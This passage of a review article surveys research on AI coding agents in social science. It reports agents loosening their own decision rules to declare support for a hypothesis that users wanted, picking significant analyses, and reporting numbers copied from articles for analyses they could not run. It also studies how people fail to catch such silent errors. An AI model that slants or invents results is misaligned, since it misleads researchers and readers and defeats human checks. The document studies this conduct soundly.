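| Codex, asked for support | 24.7% | 5 of 20 |

The share of runs in which Claude Code supported the hypothesis rose from 10 to 90 percent, although the change in its coefficients was small enough to be due to chance.

For example, in a run of 50 regressions, the rates in the table imply that about nine would show a significant negative effect after a neutral request and about 13 after a request for support. Either number is enough to fill a results section, so an agent that discusses only those regressions can write that the data support the hypothesis. An agent that goes by what most of the regressions show will write that the data do not support it.

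The verdict therefore depends on a rule for drawing one conclusion from many estimates. One of Claude Code's plans, for example, required significant negative effects for at least four of six survey questions. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to missing rules. Eleven of the 20 plans contained an explicit rule after the neutral request, and eight did after the request for support.

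That drop is too small to explain the reversal, and the paper's counts suggest that the cause lies in a later step. After the request for support, 12 plans had no rule, so at least six of the 18 favourable verdicts came from the eight runs that had one. After the neutral request, none of the 11 runs with a rule reached a favourable verdict. The agent's use of its rule at the end fell more sharply. Ten conclusions quoted a rule from the plan after the neutral request, and only two did after the request for support.

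In three runs, the agent openly loosened its rule for declaring support. In one of them, the planned main test used a combined index of all the survey questions, and the result wasn't significant. The agent acknowledged in its conclusion that the answer depended on how it summarized the questions, then used a more lenient count of individual questions and declared support.

Claude Code was arguably following instructions, since the user had asked for the results that fitted best. Alizadeh and colleagues don't treat its behaviour as deliberate manipulation. Codex mostly didn't comply with the same request, so the behaviour isn't common to all coding agents.

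Someone who reads only the conclusion cannot tell which request produced it. If 100 users asked neutrally, another 100 asked for a favourable conclusion, and Claude Code behaved as it did here, it would write 10 favourable conclusions for the first group and 90 for the second. Nine in ten of the favourable conclusions would then come from users who had asked for them, although all the conclusions would be based on the same data.

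Readers are better protected if they also see every estimate, because the full set of coefficients looks much the same under both requests. As a further protection, researchers can write the rule before the analysis and have ordinary software apply it, which leaves the agent nothing to interpret. Bertran and colleagues would also require researchers to publish their prompts along with their code and data.

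People have the same weakness to some degree. In the 73-team project, the share of a team's tests that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions.

### When a belief does change the estimate

Miao and colleagues used the same immigration question but reached a different conclusion about beliefs. Their agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and each had either a pro-immigration or an anti-immigration belief in its prompt. No agent was asked for a particular result. In each of ten rounds, an agent fitted ten statistical models and saw the results before planning the next round. It then chose one of the 100 models to report.

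The agents' estimates agreed with their assigned beliefs. The two sides' estimates of how much support for welfare changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one point differed by an average of 2.0 percentage points. Among 42 human teams with a stated position on immigration, the gap was 2.8 points, so the agents' gap was 72 percent as large. Agents assigned opposing beliefs also produced different results on three other questions, about coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight.

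Next, the researchers shuffled the immigration data so that it had no real connection with attitudes to welfare. A gap of 0.8 points remained, which can only have come from the agents' choices.

In the log of all 100 models, the two sides had nearly identical results in the first round. The gap widened from round to round, and again when each agent picked its final model. In one case, two agents both found that simple regressions gave mostly negative effects. The anti-immigration agent took this as evidence for its view. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries were distorting the result and adjusted for them.

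This kind of bias is hard to object to because adjusting for differences between countries is good practice. The fault is applying the stricter standard only to unwelcome results, which isn't visible in any single report. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86 percent of the reports, and the gaps above come only from reports that passed this review.

The bias was much larger in statistical significance than in the estimates. Researchers often express significance as a z-score, the estimate divided by its standard error, and a z-score above about 2 or below about -2 counts as significant. The two sides' average z-scores differed by 5.7 for the agents and 0.6 for the human teams. Since the agents' estimates were closer together than the humans', the agents' standard errors must generally have been smaller, so agents with opposite beliefs could both sound very certain.

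Several differences may explain why a belief moved the estimates here but not in the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues. The models were different, and Miao and colleagues compared two opposing beliefs, a wider contrast than one belief against none. A more interesting difference is that Miao and colleagues made every agent search for ten rounds and then pick a winner, while Alizadeh and colleagues let the agents decide how much to run and averaged all the resulting estimates, which hides any selection at the end. Their agents may have behaved more like Miao's in the first round, before the estimates under the two beliefs had diverged. This is a guess, because nobody has yet run both procedures on the same model, but it would mean that a belief distorts the estimates more the longer an agent can search with the results in view.

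Gunsilius and colleagues, who proposed replaying an agent to correct its p-values, found signs of such a search in newer agents. The agents' reported p-values bunched just below 0.05. Most of the significance came from how the agents measured employment and whether they adjusted for the employer's chain. Yet two AI reviewers, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, judged up to 99.5 percent of the analyses to be sound. The researchers think the agents chose analyses partly because they seemed sensible and partly because they came out significant. Better models may therefore produce analyses with fewer faults while still favouring significant results.

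### Measuring how unusual a reported analysis is

Miao and colleagues propose a number that would expose some of this selection. The m-value is the chance that another plausible analysis of the same data would give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one:

m = P(claim from another analysis is at least as extreme as the reported claim)

The m-value is the share of plausible analyses of the same data that give a result at least as extreme as the published one. To estimate it, agents carry out and record many such analyses. If 30 out of 1,000 give a result at least that extreme, m is 0.03. A p-value instead concerns chance in the data when the analysis is fixed.

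If people picked at random from the plausible analyses, about 5 percent of reported results would have an m-value below 0.05. In the immigration project with human analysts, 13.5 percent did, which is more than chance would produce, but most of the analyses were not extreme.

The m-value depends on which analyses the agents produce. If agents rarely include Eastern Europe, a human analysis that does include it may look extreme for that reason alone. If all the plausible analyses share a bias, a wrong result can have an m-value near 0.5.

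### How far apart AI analysts land

Agents can reach different results even when the request doesn't favor a particular answer. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents the same ten years of trading data for SPY, a large American stock fund, and had each test six hypotheses about how well the market was working. The answers varied substantially, largely because agents measured the same thing differently. For example, some measured trading volume in dollars and others in shares.

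Measuring trading volume in dollars rather than shares can reverse a finding. If a fund's price doubles while the number of shares traded falls by 20 percent, volume in dollars rises by 60 percent (2 × 0.8 = 1.6). Two agents could then report opposite trends without either making a mistake.

Economists call this spread between analysts a nonstandard error, as distinct from the standard error, which reflects chance in the data. A published confidence interval normally includes only the standard error. If both errors are 2 points and unrelated, the combined uncertainty is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points, so the published interval is roughly 30 percent too narrow.

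*When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), which describes the same set-up of 150 agents and six hypotheses, concludes that the agents disagree about as much as human teams do. In *AI “Errors”*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) used AI models to repeat a different finance experiment that 164 human teams had completed. They found that the AI results were distributed differently from the human ones, and that the AI models concentrated on a narrower set of choices. The two findings are compatible, since analysts who use few methods can still disagree widely if those methods give very different answers.

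Human researchers' results can vary widely even when they analyze the same data. In a well-known 2018 project, 29 teams used one dataset to examine whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine didn't. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, according to *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026). A ratio of 1 means no difference, so the lowest estimate implied slightly lower odds of a red card for players with darker skin, and the highest implied nearly triple the odds. Neither the teams' expertise nor their prior beliefs explained the variation.

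Organisers of such projects may have chosen questions on which researchers disagree about methods, which would make results seem to vary more than they do in ordinary research. SCORE, a large programme that examined the credibility of published social science, offers a broader comparison. In its robustness study, 34 percent of reanalyses matched the original result within a narrow tolerance. This doesn't mean that two-thirds of the original claims were wrong, because a reanalysis can fall outside that tolerance and still support the same conclusion. Still, when an agent's estimate differs from a published one, its result is like that of many competent human reanalysts.

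The bigger difference between people and agents is how easily someone can exploit the spread in their results. An organiser needs months to assemble dozens of human teams, and the teams' answers are usually public. One of Miao's agents took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. A researcher could run 40 of them for under $70, keep the most convenient report and delete the rest. For the same money, the researcher could publish all 40 reports and show how much the answer varies.

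### Tests with a known answer

Nobody knows the true effect of immigration on support for social policy, so experiments on that question can't show whether a request moved an agent's result towards the truth or away from it. Allen and Peterson avoided this problem by simulating prices at 50 hospitals before and after a merger that affected 18 of them. They built in an effect that started late and differed between groups, but that difference-in-differences could recover. They then tested 14 language models with neutral requests and with requests that hinted at a desired outcome.

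The experiments separately measure two qualities that users may assume go together. Intelligence is how often a model reaches the correct conclusion after a neutral request. Integrity is how far it sticks to that conclusion when the request hints at a different one but the evidence stays the same. The models that scored highest on intelligence often scored lowest on integrity.

The results suggest that more capable models are more easily swayed by hints, at least among the models tested, which date from early 2026 or before. A more capable model can analyse the data in more ways and better predict what the user would like to hear, so it has more opportunity to produce that result. The opposite was also plausible, because such a model might be better at identifying irrelevant hints. If the pattern continues, a benchmark that uses only neutral requests could mislead buyers. Suppose one model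 is right 90 percent of the time after a neutral request and 60 percent after a hint, while another is right 75 and 70 percent of the time. The first would score higher on the benchmark, but the second would be more reliable for users who hint at a favourite hypothesis.

The simulated mergers can't show whether a model would notice that a real study's comparison group was on a different trend from the treated group, because they included a valid comparison group by design. They test whether a hint can draw a model away from a correct answer it could have reached.

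An analysis that can't be run also has a known answer, since the agent should report that it can't be run. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, asked Claude Code and Codex to reproduce published results from the original data and code. Ten of the 221 tasks were impossible because something essential was missing. When given only the data and code, both agents reported this every time.

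The researchers then added the published article, which contained the expected numbers. Over three runs of the ten impossible tasks, Claude Code's accuracy fell to 63.3 percent (19 of 30 attempts) and Codex's to 90 percent (27 of 30). When the agents failed, they tended to take the number from the article. Prompts that stressed agreement with the published results also led agents to report numbers for analyses they couldn't have run. Without the article, Claude Code was more accurate across all 221 tasks, at 93.4 percent against Codex's 62.1 percent. The more capable agent was again swayed more often, though ten tasks are too few to establish a rule.

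### What a fixed question leaves out

These experiments are good evidence that the wording of a request can change the result an agent reports, but they give almost no indication of how often this happens in practice, because nobody has counted how many researchers ask for support for a hypothesis, hint that they want it or ask neutrally. A user who repeatedly rewords a request after seeing the output may also influence the result more than any single prompt in these tests.

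The evidence is narrow in other ways. *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, an earlier version of the immigration study, acknowledges that it covers only one observational question and two agents, and that its short tasks leave out the peer review, collaboration and revision that a real paper goes through. Some of those steps might correct a slanted verdict, but a co-author who shares the hypothesis could reinforce the slant.

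The largest omission in these experiments is that none tests how the request affects the agent's choice of question. In every experiment, the researchers supplied both the hypothesis and the data, while pipelines such as APE let the agent choose them. In such a pipeline, an agent asked for a striking result could comply before it fits any final model, by picking a question whose answer is already striking.

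This would be easy with the immigration data, which include six separate questions about social policy. Even if immigration had no effect on the answers to any of them, six independent tests would give at least one significant negative result about 14 percent of the time. An agent free to choose its hypothesis could then write a paper about one question, such as housing, with a plan, a rule and a conclusion that all agree, while an agent with a fixed hypothesis would have to explain the other five results.

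Researchers could test whether the request sways the result by giving agents a large dataset and no hypothesis, and varying only whether they ask for an important finding or an informative one. They would need to log every result each agent saw before it settled on a question, then test its chosen hypothesis on data it had never seen. If the striking findings shrank more in the new data when researchers had asked for an important finding, the request would have influenced the choice of question.

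## How well people check the work

Many builders of AI co-scientists count on a person to catch a slanted verdict or a badly chosen comparison group before publication. HLER, for example, stops twice for a researcher's approval. Researchers have tested how well people find coding errors in published studies, but they have much less evidence on how well people judge an identification strategy or a machine-proposed hypothesis.

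### A trial with 103 teams

In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams at seven events in 2024. Each team checked one study from a leading journal in economics, political science or psychology. The teams had seven hours to reproduce a few results, look for coding errors and propose up to two robustness checks. The organisers chose studies with coding errors that they knew about but had not made public.

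Teams were also randomly assigned to one of three levels of AI use. Human-only teams could not use AI, and AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked. AI-led teams had to put everything through ChatGPT, and the organisers asked them not to read the article, the code or the data themselves. Major errors were those that could affect the claim under test, such as a mistake in how the code builds the outcome variable.

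| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Ran at least one good robustness check | 94% | 94% | 57% |

The AI-led teams were slower and did worse on nearly every task. The AI-assisted teams did about as well as the human-only teams on most tasks, but found fewer than half as many major errors. After adjusting for differences between teams and events, the gap was 1.02 major errors per team (95 percent interval, 0.30 to 1.74).

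Because the teams did not choose whether to use ChatGPT, access to it probably made the AI-assisted teams worse at finding major errors. But the evidence is weaker than the interval suggests. Without the adjustments, the p-value is 0.049. The human-only average also depends heavily on a few teams that found many errors, and human-only teams using the statistics program Stata found significantly more than any other group. Measured by the share of known errors they missed, AI-assisted teams did only about 4 percentage points worse, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

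By that second measure, the average team missed 85 percent of the known errors. The regression results imply that human-only teams missed roughly 78 percent on average, AI-assisted teams 82 percent and AI-led teams 93 percent. If three human-only teams checked the same paper independently, and each had a 78 percent chance of missing a given error, all three would miss it 47 percent of the time (0.78³). The true figure is probably higher, because some errors are hard for everyone to see.

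These people knew they were supposed to look for errors, whereas a referee or co-author may not be looking for them. But they had one day with an unfamiliar paper, and they became co-authors of the study however well they did. Someone with more time or a stronger incentive might find more errors.

### Why the teams with ChatGPT found fewer major errors

The trial was not designed to explain the gap. One possible explanation is over-reliance, or accepting a machine's output without checking it enough. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues suggest that some teams may have left part of the responsibility to ChatGPT. They also suggest that being observed may have affected how people behaved, and that researchers with strong coding skills or a personal stake in reproducibility may have tried harder on human-only teams, which would explain part of the gap.

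ChatGPT may also have drawn people's attention to small problems. The AI-assisted teams found slightly more minor errors than the human-only teams, although that difference could be due to chance. They found as many errors in data preparation, but fewer in the regressions and in copying results into the article. Neither of those two gaps was statistically significant at the usual level.

Among the AI-assisted teams, those that sent ChatGPT fewer prompts tended to find fewer errors. If over-reliance were simply a matter of heavy use, they should have found more. But the comparison was not randomised, and the differences were not statistically significant. More energetic teams may have both sent more prompts and read more code.

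The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now very old models, through a chat window. The AI-led teams struggled with invented file paths and long rounds of debugging. In the later test of 221 reproduction tasks, Claude Code was accurate 93.4 percent of the time when it worked alone. The tasks differed, so this rate isn't directly comparable with the earlier 37 percent, but the earlier rate clearly doesn't show what agents can do today.

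It is harder to say whether the result for AI-assisted teams still holds. A current model would find many more errors itself, so a team using one might now beat a human-only team. But if people check less as a model gets better, they may stop looking for the errors it still makes.

### Errors that give no warning

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well 36 people checked a coding agent's work on Python programming tasks. The agent's code was correct, had a defect that made the available checks fail, or had a defect but still passed the checks. Participants readily noticed when checks failed, but they often missed defects when the checks passed, and many were highly confident that they had checked the work properly. Some ran only generic tests that could not have exposed the defect, and some saw evidence of it but misread it.

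The researchers had first interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One said they checked the system's work at first, then stopped paying attention once it seemed to be doing a good job. Another said that finding a citation to a non-existent article had "snapped me out of it".

A bad comparison group is a silent defect in this sense because the code runs, the standard errors look normal, and the output contains nothing as obviously wrong as a fake citation. Participants in the experiment could have written a test that exposed the bug, but an economist can't write a test that shows what teenage employment would have been without a higher minimum wage.

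Better displays may not help much. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking agents' work. Participants given a long log of the agent's steps missed small errors that had large consequences. With a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but the display had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. A researcher's confidence at a human approval step is therefore poor evidence that the check caught the errors.

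Statistical training doesn't solve the problem either if the reviewer sees only the final report. Miao and colleagues ran an experiment in which AI agents with opposing beliefs reached opposing conclusions. Three human reviewers with PhD-level statistical training rated each of 40 analyses without knowing that an AI had produced it or which belief the AI had been given. They judged analyses from both sides of every question to be free of major methodological errors.

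The reviewers may well have judged each individual analysis correctly, because the bias was in the agents' searches, which the reviewers didn't see.

### Approving a machine's hypothesis

There is very little direct evidence on whether people approve machine-proposed hypotheses too readily. A proper test would need hypotheses that the researchers know to be true or false. It would measure how often people approve the false ones, and whether they do so more often when a machine proposed them than when a person did.

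The closest study is an opinion survey of 6,749 scientists. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, took recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science and extracted the puzzle each one addressed. They gave 26 language models the puzzle and some background, but not the preprint's own hypotheses, and asked for new ones. The scientists who wrote the preprints then rated up to five of these proposals for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and how willing they would be to adopt them.

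Social scientists rated the proposals as less novel, less feasible and less likely to be true than scientists in the other fields did, and senior social scientists were the least willing to adopt them. This is some evidence that experts don't simply accept whatever a model suggests. But the raters were judging ideas about their own papers, which they knew extremely well, whereas a researcher at HLER's first gate may be choosing among questions about an unfamiliar dataset.

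Scientists also preferred proposals that resembled their own hypotheses. They considered these less novel but more likely to be true, and how likely an idea seemed influenced their willingness to adopt it more than twice as much as novelty did. This preference may be sensible, since the scientists know their subject, but it also means that a researcher with a mistaken view of the minimum wage could find a proposal more convincing because it contains the same mistake.

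Nobody checked which hypotheses were true, so the ratings can't show whether the scientists rejected the right ones, or what happens when the list of hypotheses is skewed. All 26 models were less likely than the human authors to propose that something has no effect, so a reviewer can reject every hypothesis on a list without ever considering that the policy did nothing.

### Who uses coding agents

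The amount of work to check depends partly on how many researchers use agents. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a February and March survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists. Of the respondents, 81 percent had used generative AI in their research, but only 20 percent used a coding agent more than once a week. The share using one that often was 39 percent among economists, 25 percent among political scientists and 4 percent among education researchers.

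Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used coding agents, more than twice the rate among tenured professors. Many of the senior people who supervise, referee or approve agents' work may therefore have little experience of the mistakes agents make.

Respondents were much more hopeful about AI's effect on output than on the field. They rated whether AI makes social scientists less or more productive at writing publishable papers on a scale of 1 to 10, and 88 percent chose a number above 5, with half choosing 8 or more. But 70 percent gave a lower score when asked whether AI would make the social sciences worse or better. Both answers can be reasonable, because an author gains from an extra paper while other people have to check it. Anthropic suggests that respondents may be worried about congestion or selective reporting, but neither question covered their reasons.

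Over the previous six months, coding-agent users had posted about 75 percent more working papers and started around 10 percent more empirical projects than other researchers in the same discipline and at the same career stage. There was no evidence that they had submitted more papers to journals.

Unlike the ChatGPT trial, these comparisons can't establish cause. Respondents chose whether to use agents, and people who already wrote more papers may have adopted them first. Respondents had also volunteered for a study that offered access to Claude, so they were probably keener on AI than most of their colleagues. Anthropic, which makes Claude and published the survey, is running a randomised experiment to measure the effect on output. The survey did not measure the quality of the papers.

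### Detected writing and disclosed use

In *How do we know if writing is AI?*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) used Pangram, a commercial detector, to look for AI writing in economics papers. By summer 2026, Pangram flagged at least one 300-word passage in roughly 25 percent of working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) and almost 50 percent of economics papers on the public repository arXiv, up from almost none in 2022.

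Scott Wallsten, who interviewed Furman about Paperwright, had language models read the acknowledgments of all 11,718 NBER papers issued from 2018 to October 2026 for *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?* (Wallsten, 2026). The share of papers that disclosed using AI rose from zero to about one in twenty. Disclosure was most common in the NBER's small series on statistical methods, where eight of the 28 papers issued in 2026 disclosed it.

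The two studies measured different things. Goldsmith-Pinkham counted a paper with one flagged paragraph the same as one written entirely by a model. Wallsten counted disclosure statements, but only in the acknowledgments, so he would have missed any in a separate section at the end of a paper. A detector also can't identify AI-written code from a paper's prose, although an author may mention it.

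Part of the apparent gap comes from mixing two collections. The 50 percent figure is for arXiv, so Wallsten's one in twenty should be compared with the 25 percent for the NBER. Even if every NBER paper with a disclosure were among those Pangram flagged, only about a fifth of the flagged papers would have one.

False alarms are unlikely to explain the rest. Pangram is one of the detectors evaluated by Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, who found that it wrongly flagged fewer than one in 1,000 human-written samples. At exactly that rate, a 12,000-word paper with 40 separate passages would have a false alarm with probability:

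1 − 0.999⁴⁰ = 4%

Almost no papers from 2022 were flagged, which also suggests that the true rate is low. This evidence would be misleading only if economists have since begun to write like language models without using them.

A similar gap exists outside economics. In *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026) detected AI writing in 29 percent of American science and engineering dissertations filed in 2026, while fewer than 5 percent disclosed any use of AI.

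None of these figures measures how carefully anyone checked the research. A paragraph may be flagged because an author writing in a second language used a model to tidy up their own argument, and authors who write every word themselves may still present regressions from code that none of them has read.

### What journals ask authors to disclose

Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions*, looked up the rules of 50 leading economics journals. He found that 12 had their own guidance and 34 had only their publisher's rule, which authors might not see when they submit a paper. He found no public requirement for the other four.

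Rules on disclosing AI use vary. The American Economic Association requires authors to describe briefly any use of AI in preparing a manuscript, including editing. The Journal of Labor Economics asks for a note only when a model has written or substantially rewritten the text. Goldsmith-Pinkham doesn't object to disclosure but asks what decision it is supposed to help someone make.

Readers of a causal claim would want to know who chose the hypothesis, how many other hypotheses the agent tried, and whether a person read the code. Disclosure rules that cover only the writing don't provide that information. Under the Journal of Labor Economics wording, an author who let an agent pick the comparison group but wrote every sentence personally would have nothing to report.

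### More submissions and the people who read them

The most detailed records come from a management journal, Organization Science. Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) report in *More Versus Better* that submissions were 42 percent higher in 2024 and 2025 than in 2022 and 2023. They also used Pangram to score how much AI writing each abstract contained. According to Development Impact's *Weekly links July 31*, fewer than 40 percent of submissions now score low, and about a quarter seem mostly AI-written.

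| AI score of the abstract | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 69.6% | 3.2% |

The editors rejected most of the heavily AI-written papers before any referee saw them, probably without knowing how they had been written. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that AI made the papers worse. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared submissions by the same author, the link between the AI score and the decision was no longer significant, so the difference may come mainly from who relies on AI. Editors also judge a paper's topic and theory, so a rejection is weak evidence about whether its causal claims are true.

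The screening takes a great deal of unpaid work, and Gartenberg and colleagues write that "the humans are getting tired". The journal increased its deputy editors from 6 to 11 and its active senior editors from about 30 to 60. Some deputy editors handle more than 250 manuscripts a year.

Referees have started to use AI as well, and more than 30 percent of the journal's reviews now contain some AI writing. *The actual AI problem in academic economics*, an opinion piece on Economist Writing Every Day, says referees are tempted because they are mostly unpaid and ChatGPT can help them finish in less than an hour a job that otherwise takes between half a day and a day and a half.

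Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same manuscript, adjusting for each reviewer's habits. Reviews with more AI writing used more words about theory and fewer about data, but did not differ significantly in their use of words about regressions and identification. AI-written reviews had no detectable effect on whether the journal rejected a paper, possibly because editors ignored them. If so, they did little harm, but an editor who asked for three reviews might have received only two useful ones.

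Economics has seen less of a surge. In Goldsmith-Pinkham's September figures, the number of working papers had grown substantially, but submissions had grown less. He suggests that economists' habit of presenting and defending their work makes it harder to submit a paper they barely understand. He contrasts this with an account of interviews about ten papers that a large AI conference had rejected without review, in which only one group of authors could answer all the questions about its own paper. Ten rejected papers are not a fair sample of the field, but questioning authors tests their understanding in a way that reading a fluent manuscript doesn't.

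Checking research also costs far more than producing it. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues cite an average cost of $365 to reproduce one study at ten leading economics journals, while a run of HLER costs at most $1.50. At $365 each, reproducing Project APE's 1,000 papers would cost $365,000. Agents can now do much of this work for less, but someone would still have to read each paper and decide whether its comparison group made sense.

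## Tests of automated error checkers

A verifier is a model or pipeline that looks for errors in a finished paper, its code and its data. It can read papers much faster than a referee, but its users need to know how many errors it misses and how many of the errors it reports are real. Researchers can measure this properly only on papers whose errors they already know.

Automated error checkers can be tested on published papers that turned out to be wrong. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* presents SPOT, a collection of 83 such papers containing 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. None of the models first tested on it found more than about 21 percent of the errors. Researchers can also insert an error into a sound paper. They then know exactly what the checker should find, but inserted errors may be easier or harder to spot than those that authors and agents actually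 make.

### The CRED benchmark

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott built a benchmark around their CRED codebook, the list of error types behind the scan that found severe errors in 842 of Project APE's papers. In the main test, each paper has one known error. The benchmark uses two measures:

recall = known errors that the verifier reports / all known errors

precision = reported errors that are real / all reported errors

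Recall is easy to score with a list of known errors, but precision is harder because a paper with one known error may contain others that aren't on the list. When a verifier reports something that isn't listed, a person has to decide whether it is a real error. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had an expert do this.

The tests covered 80 combinations of models and settings. About eighteen months before the September 2026 report, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, found around 30 percent of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found about 83 percent, and in July, Codex 5.6 Sol, a version of OpenAI's coding agent, found 99 percent. The average human team in the ChatGPT trial by Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues found 15 percent of known errors, although those teams had one day and a different set of papers.

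The 99 percent figure applies only to the kinds of errors in the codebook. If a fifth of the errors that matter were of other kinds and the verifier found none of them, it would find 0.8 × 0.99, or about 79 percent, of all the errors that matter.

Verifiers have also become much cheaper. The lowest price of a check with 50 percent recall fell about 90-fold in a year, and the price of 20 percent recall fell more than 400-fold in eight months. A verifier that misses half the errors may not seem worth having, but a researcher can run several and combine their reports. If seven verifiers each have 50 percent recall and make unrelated mistakes, the chance that at least one of them finds a given error is:

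1 − 0.5⁷ = 99%

Language models miss many of the same errors, so combining verifiers helps less than it would if each missed different ones. Each verifier also adds its own false alarms. Even so, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that combinations made up largely of models with downloadable weights were very good value for money.

### Papers with several errors

A careless paper usually has more than one error, and someone who wants to rely on it needs the verifier to find all of them. If a paper has five errors and the verifier has an 83 percent chance of catching each one independently, the chance that it catches all five is:

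0.83⁵ = 39%

A verifier with 99 percent recall would have a 95 percent chance of catching every error in a paper with five errors. This assumes that recall stays the same however many errors a paper contains, but Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tested 18 verifiers on papers with two errors and found that recall was lower. If recall fell from 83 to 75 percent on a paper with five errors, the chance of catching them all would be 24 percent.

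One possible reason for the fall is that verifiers search less thoroughly after finding a serious problem. An early error can also hide a later one. If a script downloads the wrong file, for instance, it is hard to tell whether the regression would have been right with the correct file.

An author could correct the reported errors and run the verifier again. With 83 percent recall in each round and independent misses, two rounds would catch all five errors 86 percent of the time. But a verifier that misses an error once may well miss it again, so a different model would be better for the second round.

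### False alarms and confidence scores

A verifier could reach 100 percent recall by reporting every sentence as an error, so recall means little without precision. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision on an earlier model, Codex 5.5, which had the best recall when they chose it. They give no matching estimate of how often Codex 5.6 Sol, which reached 99 percent recall, raises false alarms.

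Precision also depends on the papers being checked. The table shows a hypothetical verifier with 99 percent recall that raises one false alarm for every two papers it checks.

| 1,000 papers with | Real errors reported | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five errors each | 4,950 | 500 | 91% |
| One error in every ten papers | 99 | 500 | 17% |

The verifier behaves the same way in both rows. Someone who measured its precision on error-filled machine-written papers and then used it on carefully edited journal articles would get far more false alarms per real error than they expected.

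Published precision figures are fairly high, but they come from AI research, where verifiers can often run the experiments. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker for published AI papers. Experts reviewed 316 issues it found and confirmed 263, or 83 percent.

A verifier can attach a confidence score to each report, which would help people decide what to read first. If the scores are well calibrated, nine in ten reports with 90 percent confidence describe real errors. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that current scores are too poorly calibrated to show when a person can skip the review. Suppose a journal sends authors every report with at least 90 percent confidence, without reviewing it first. If only 70 percent of those reports are correct, authors will receive 300 false reports in every 1,000.

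### Reading the code as well as the paper

Many AI reviewers see only the manuscript. In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues built a verifier that also examines the code behind machine-written papers in AI research. A coding agent lists the figure labels and the numbers reported in the tables and results section. It then checks whether the code contradicts them, and runs the code when reading it isn't enough to tell.

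The researchers use "fabrication" for any mismatch between a paper and its code or output, including accidental ones. In one example, a paper reported a success rate of 85.5 percent and defined success as reaching a goal within a time limit. The code never measured this and instead added random noise to a fixed value of 0.85.

The verifier checked 6,978 claims from 144 papers. It confirmed half, classed 21.2 percent as fabrications and could not decide about the rest. When Chen and colleagues compared it with AI reviewers on conference papers, the reviewers missed more than 85 percent of the fabrications, which is unsurprising because a made-up number looks the same as a real one on the page.

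Chen and colleagues tried two agents on 30 of the papers and had human experts check every fabrication they reported.

| Agent | Fabrications reported | Confirmed by experts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 144 | 142 | 98.6% |
| Codex | 337 | 270 | 80.1% |

Claude Code was chosen because it raised almost no false alarms. But Codex found 270 confirmed fabrications in the same papers, while Claude Code found 142. If the two agents counted in the same way, Claude Code's recall was at most 53 percent. They may not have, since each drew up its own list of claims. An author checking a draft might still prefer Codex and accept its 67 false alarms, while a journal planning to accuse someone of fabrication would have good reason to prefer Claude Code.

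### Rebuilding a study from its description

Rerunning a study's code shows whether it produces the published numbers, but a rerun repeats any mistakes in the code. IZA, a labour economics institute, describes a project in which human teams fully reproduced more than 85 percent of results but found coding errors in about a quarter of the studies, excluding minor errors. One study had many duplicated observations.

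A stricter test is to write new code from a paper's description of its methods. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues had agents do this for 48 economics and political science papers. People had already fully reproduced all 48 with the original code.

First, a language model describes the paper's data, variables and regressions, then extracts the results tables and deletes every number from them. An agent receives the description, the empty tables and the original data, and must write Python code to fill in the tables. It never sees the paper, the original code or the results. This matters because agents often copied the results in early versions of the system that included them.

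Ordinary software compares the new tables with the published ones, cell by cell. A value within 2 percent of the original gets an A, and one with the wrong sign gets an E. For the three best agents, over 85 percent of regression coefficients had the same sign as the original, and over 70 percent fell within the original's 95 percent confidence interval.

These results are impressive for agents that had to replace an average of 5,324 lines of code per study, but less impressive as a way to detect errors. The papers contain about 107 coefficients each, so 85 percent sign agreement would leave around 16 coefficients per paper with the wrong sign, even though people had already reproduced every paper. Some of these coefficients are probably close to zero, where a tiny change in the analysis can reverse the sign. But a journal that treated each disagreement as an author's mistake would report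 mistakes in nearly every paper.

Kohler and colleagues therefore added a step that looks for the cause. Another agent compares the original code with the new code and traces each gap to one of four sources:

- data missing from the published files;
- a paper that describes its own code incompletely or wrongly;
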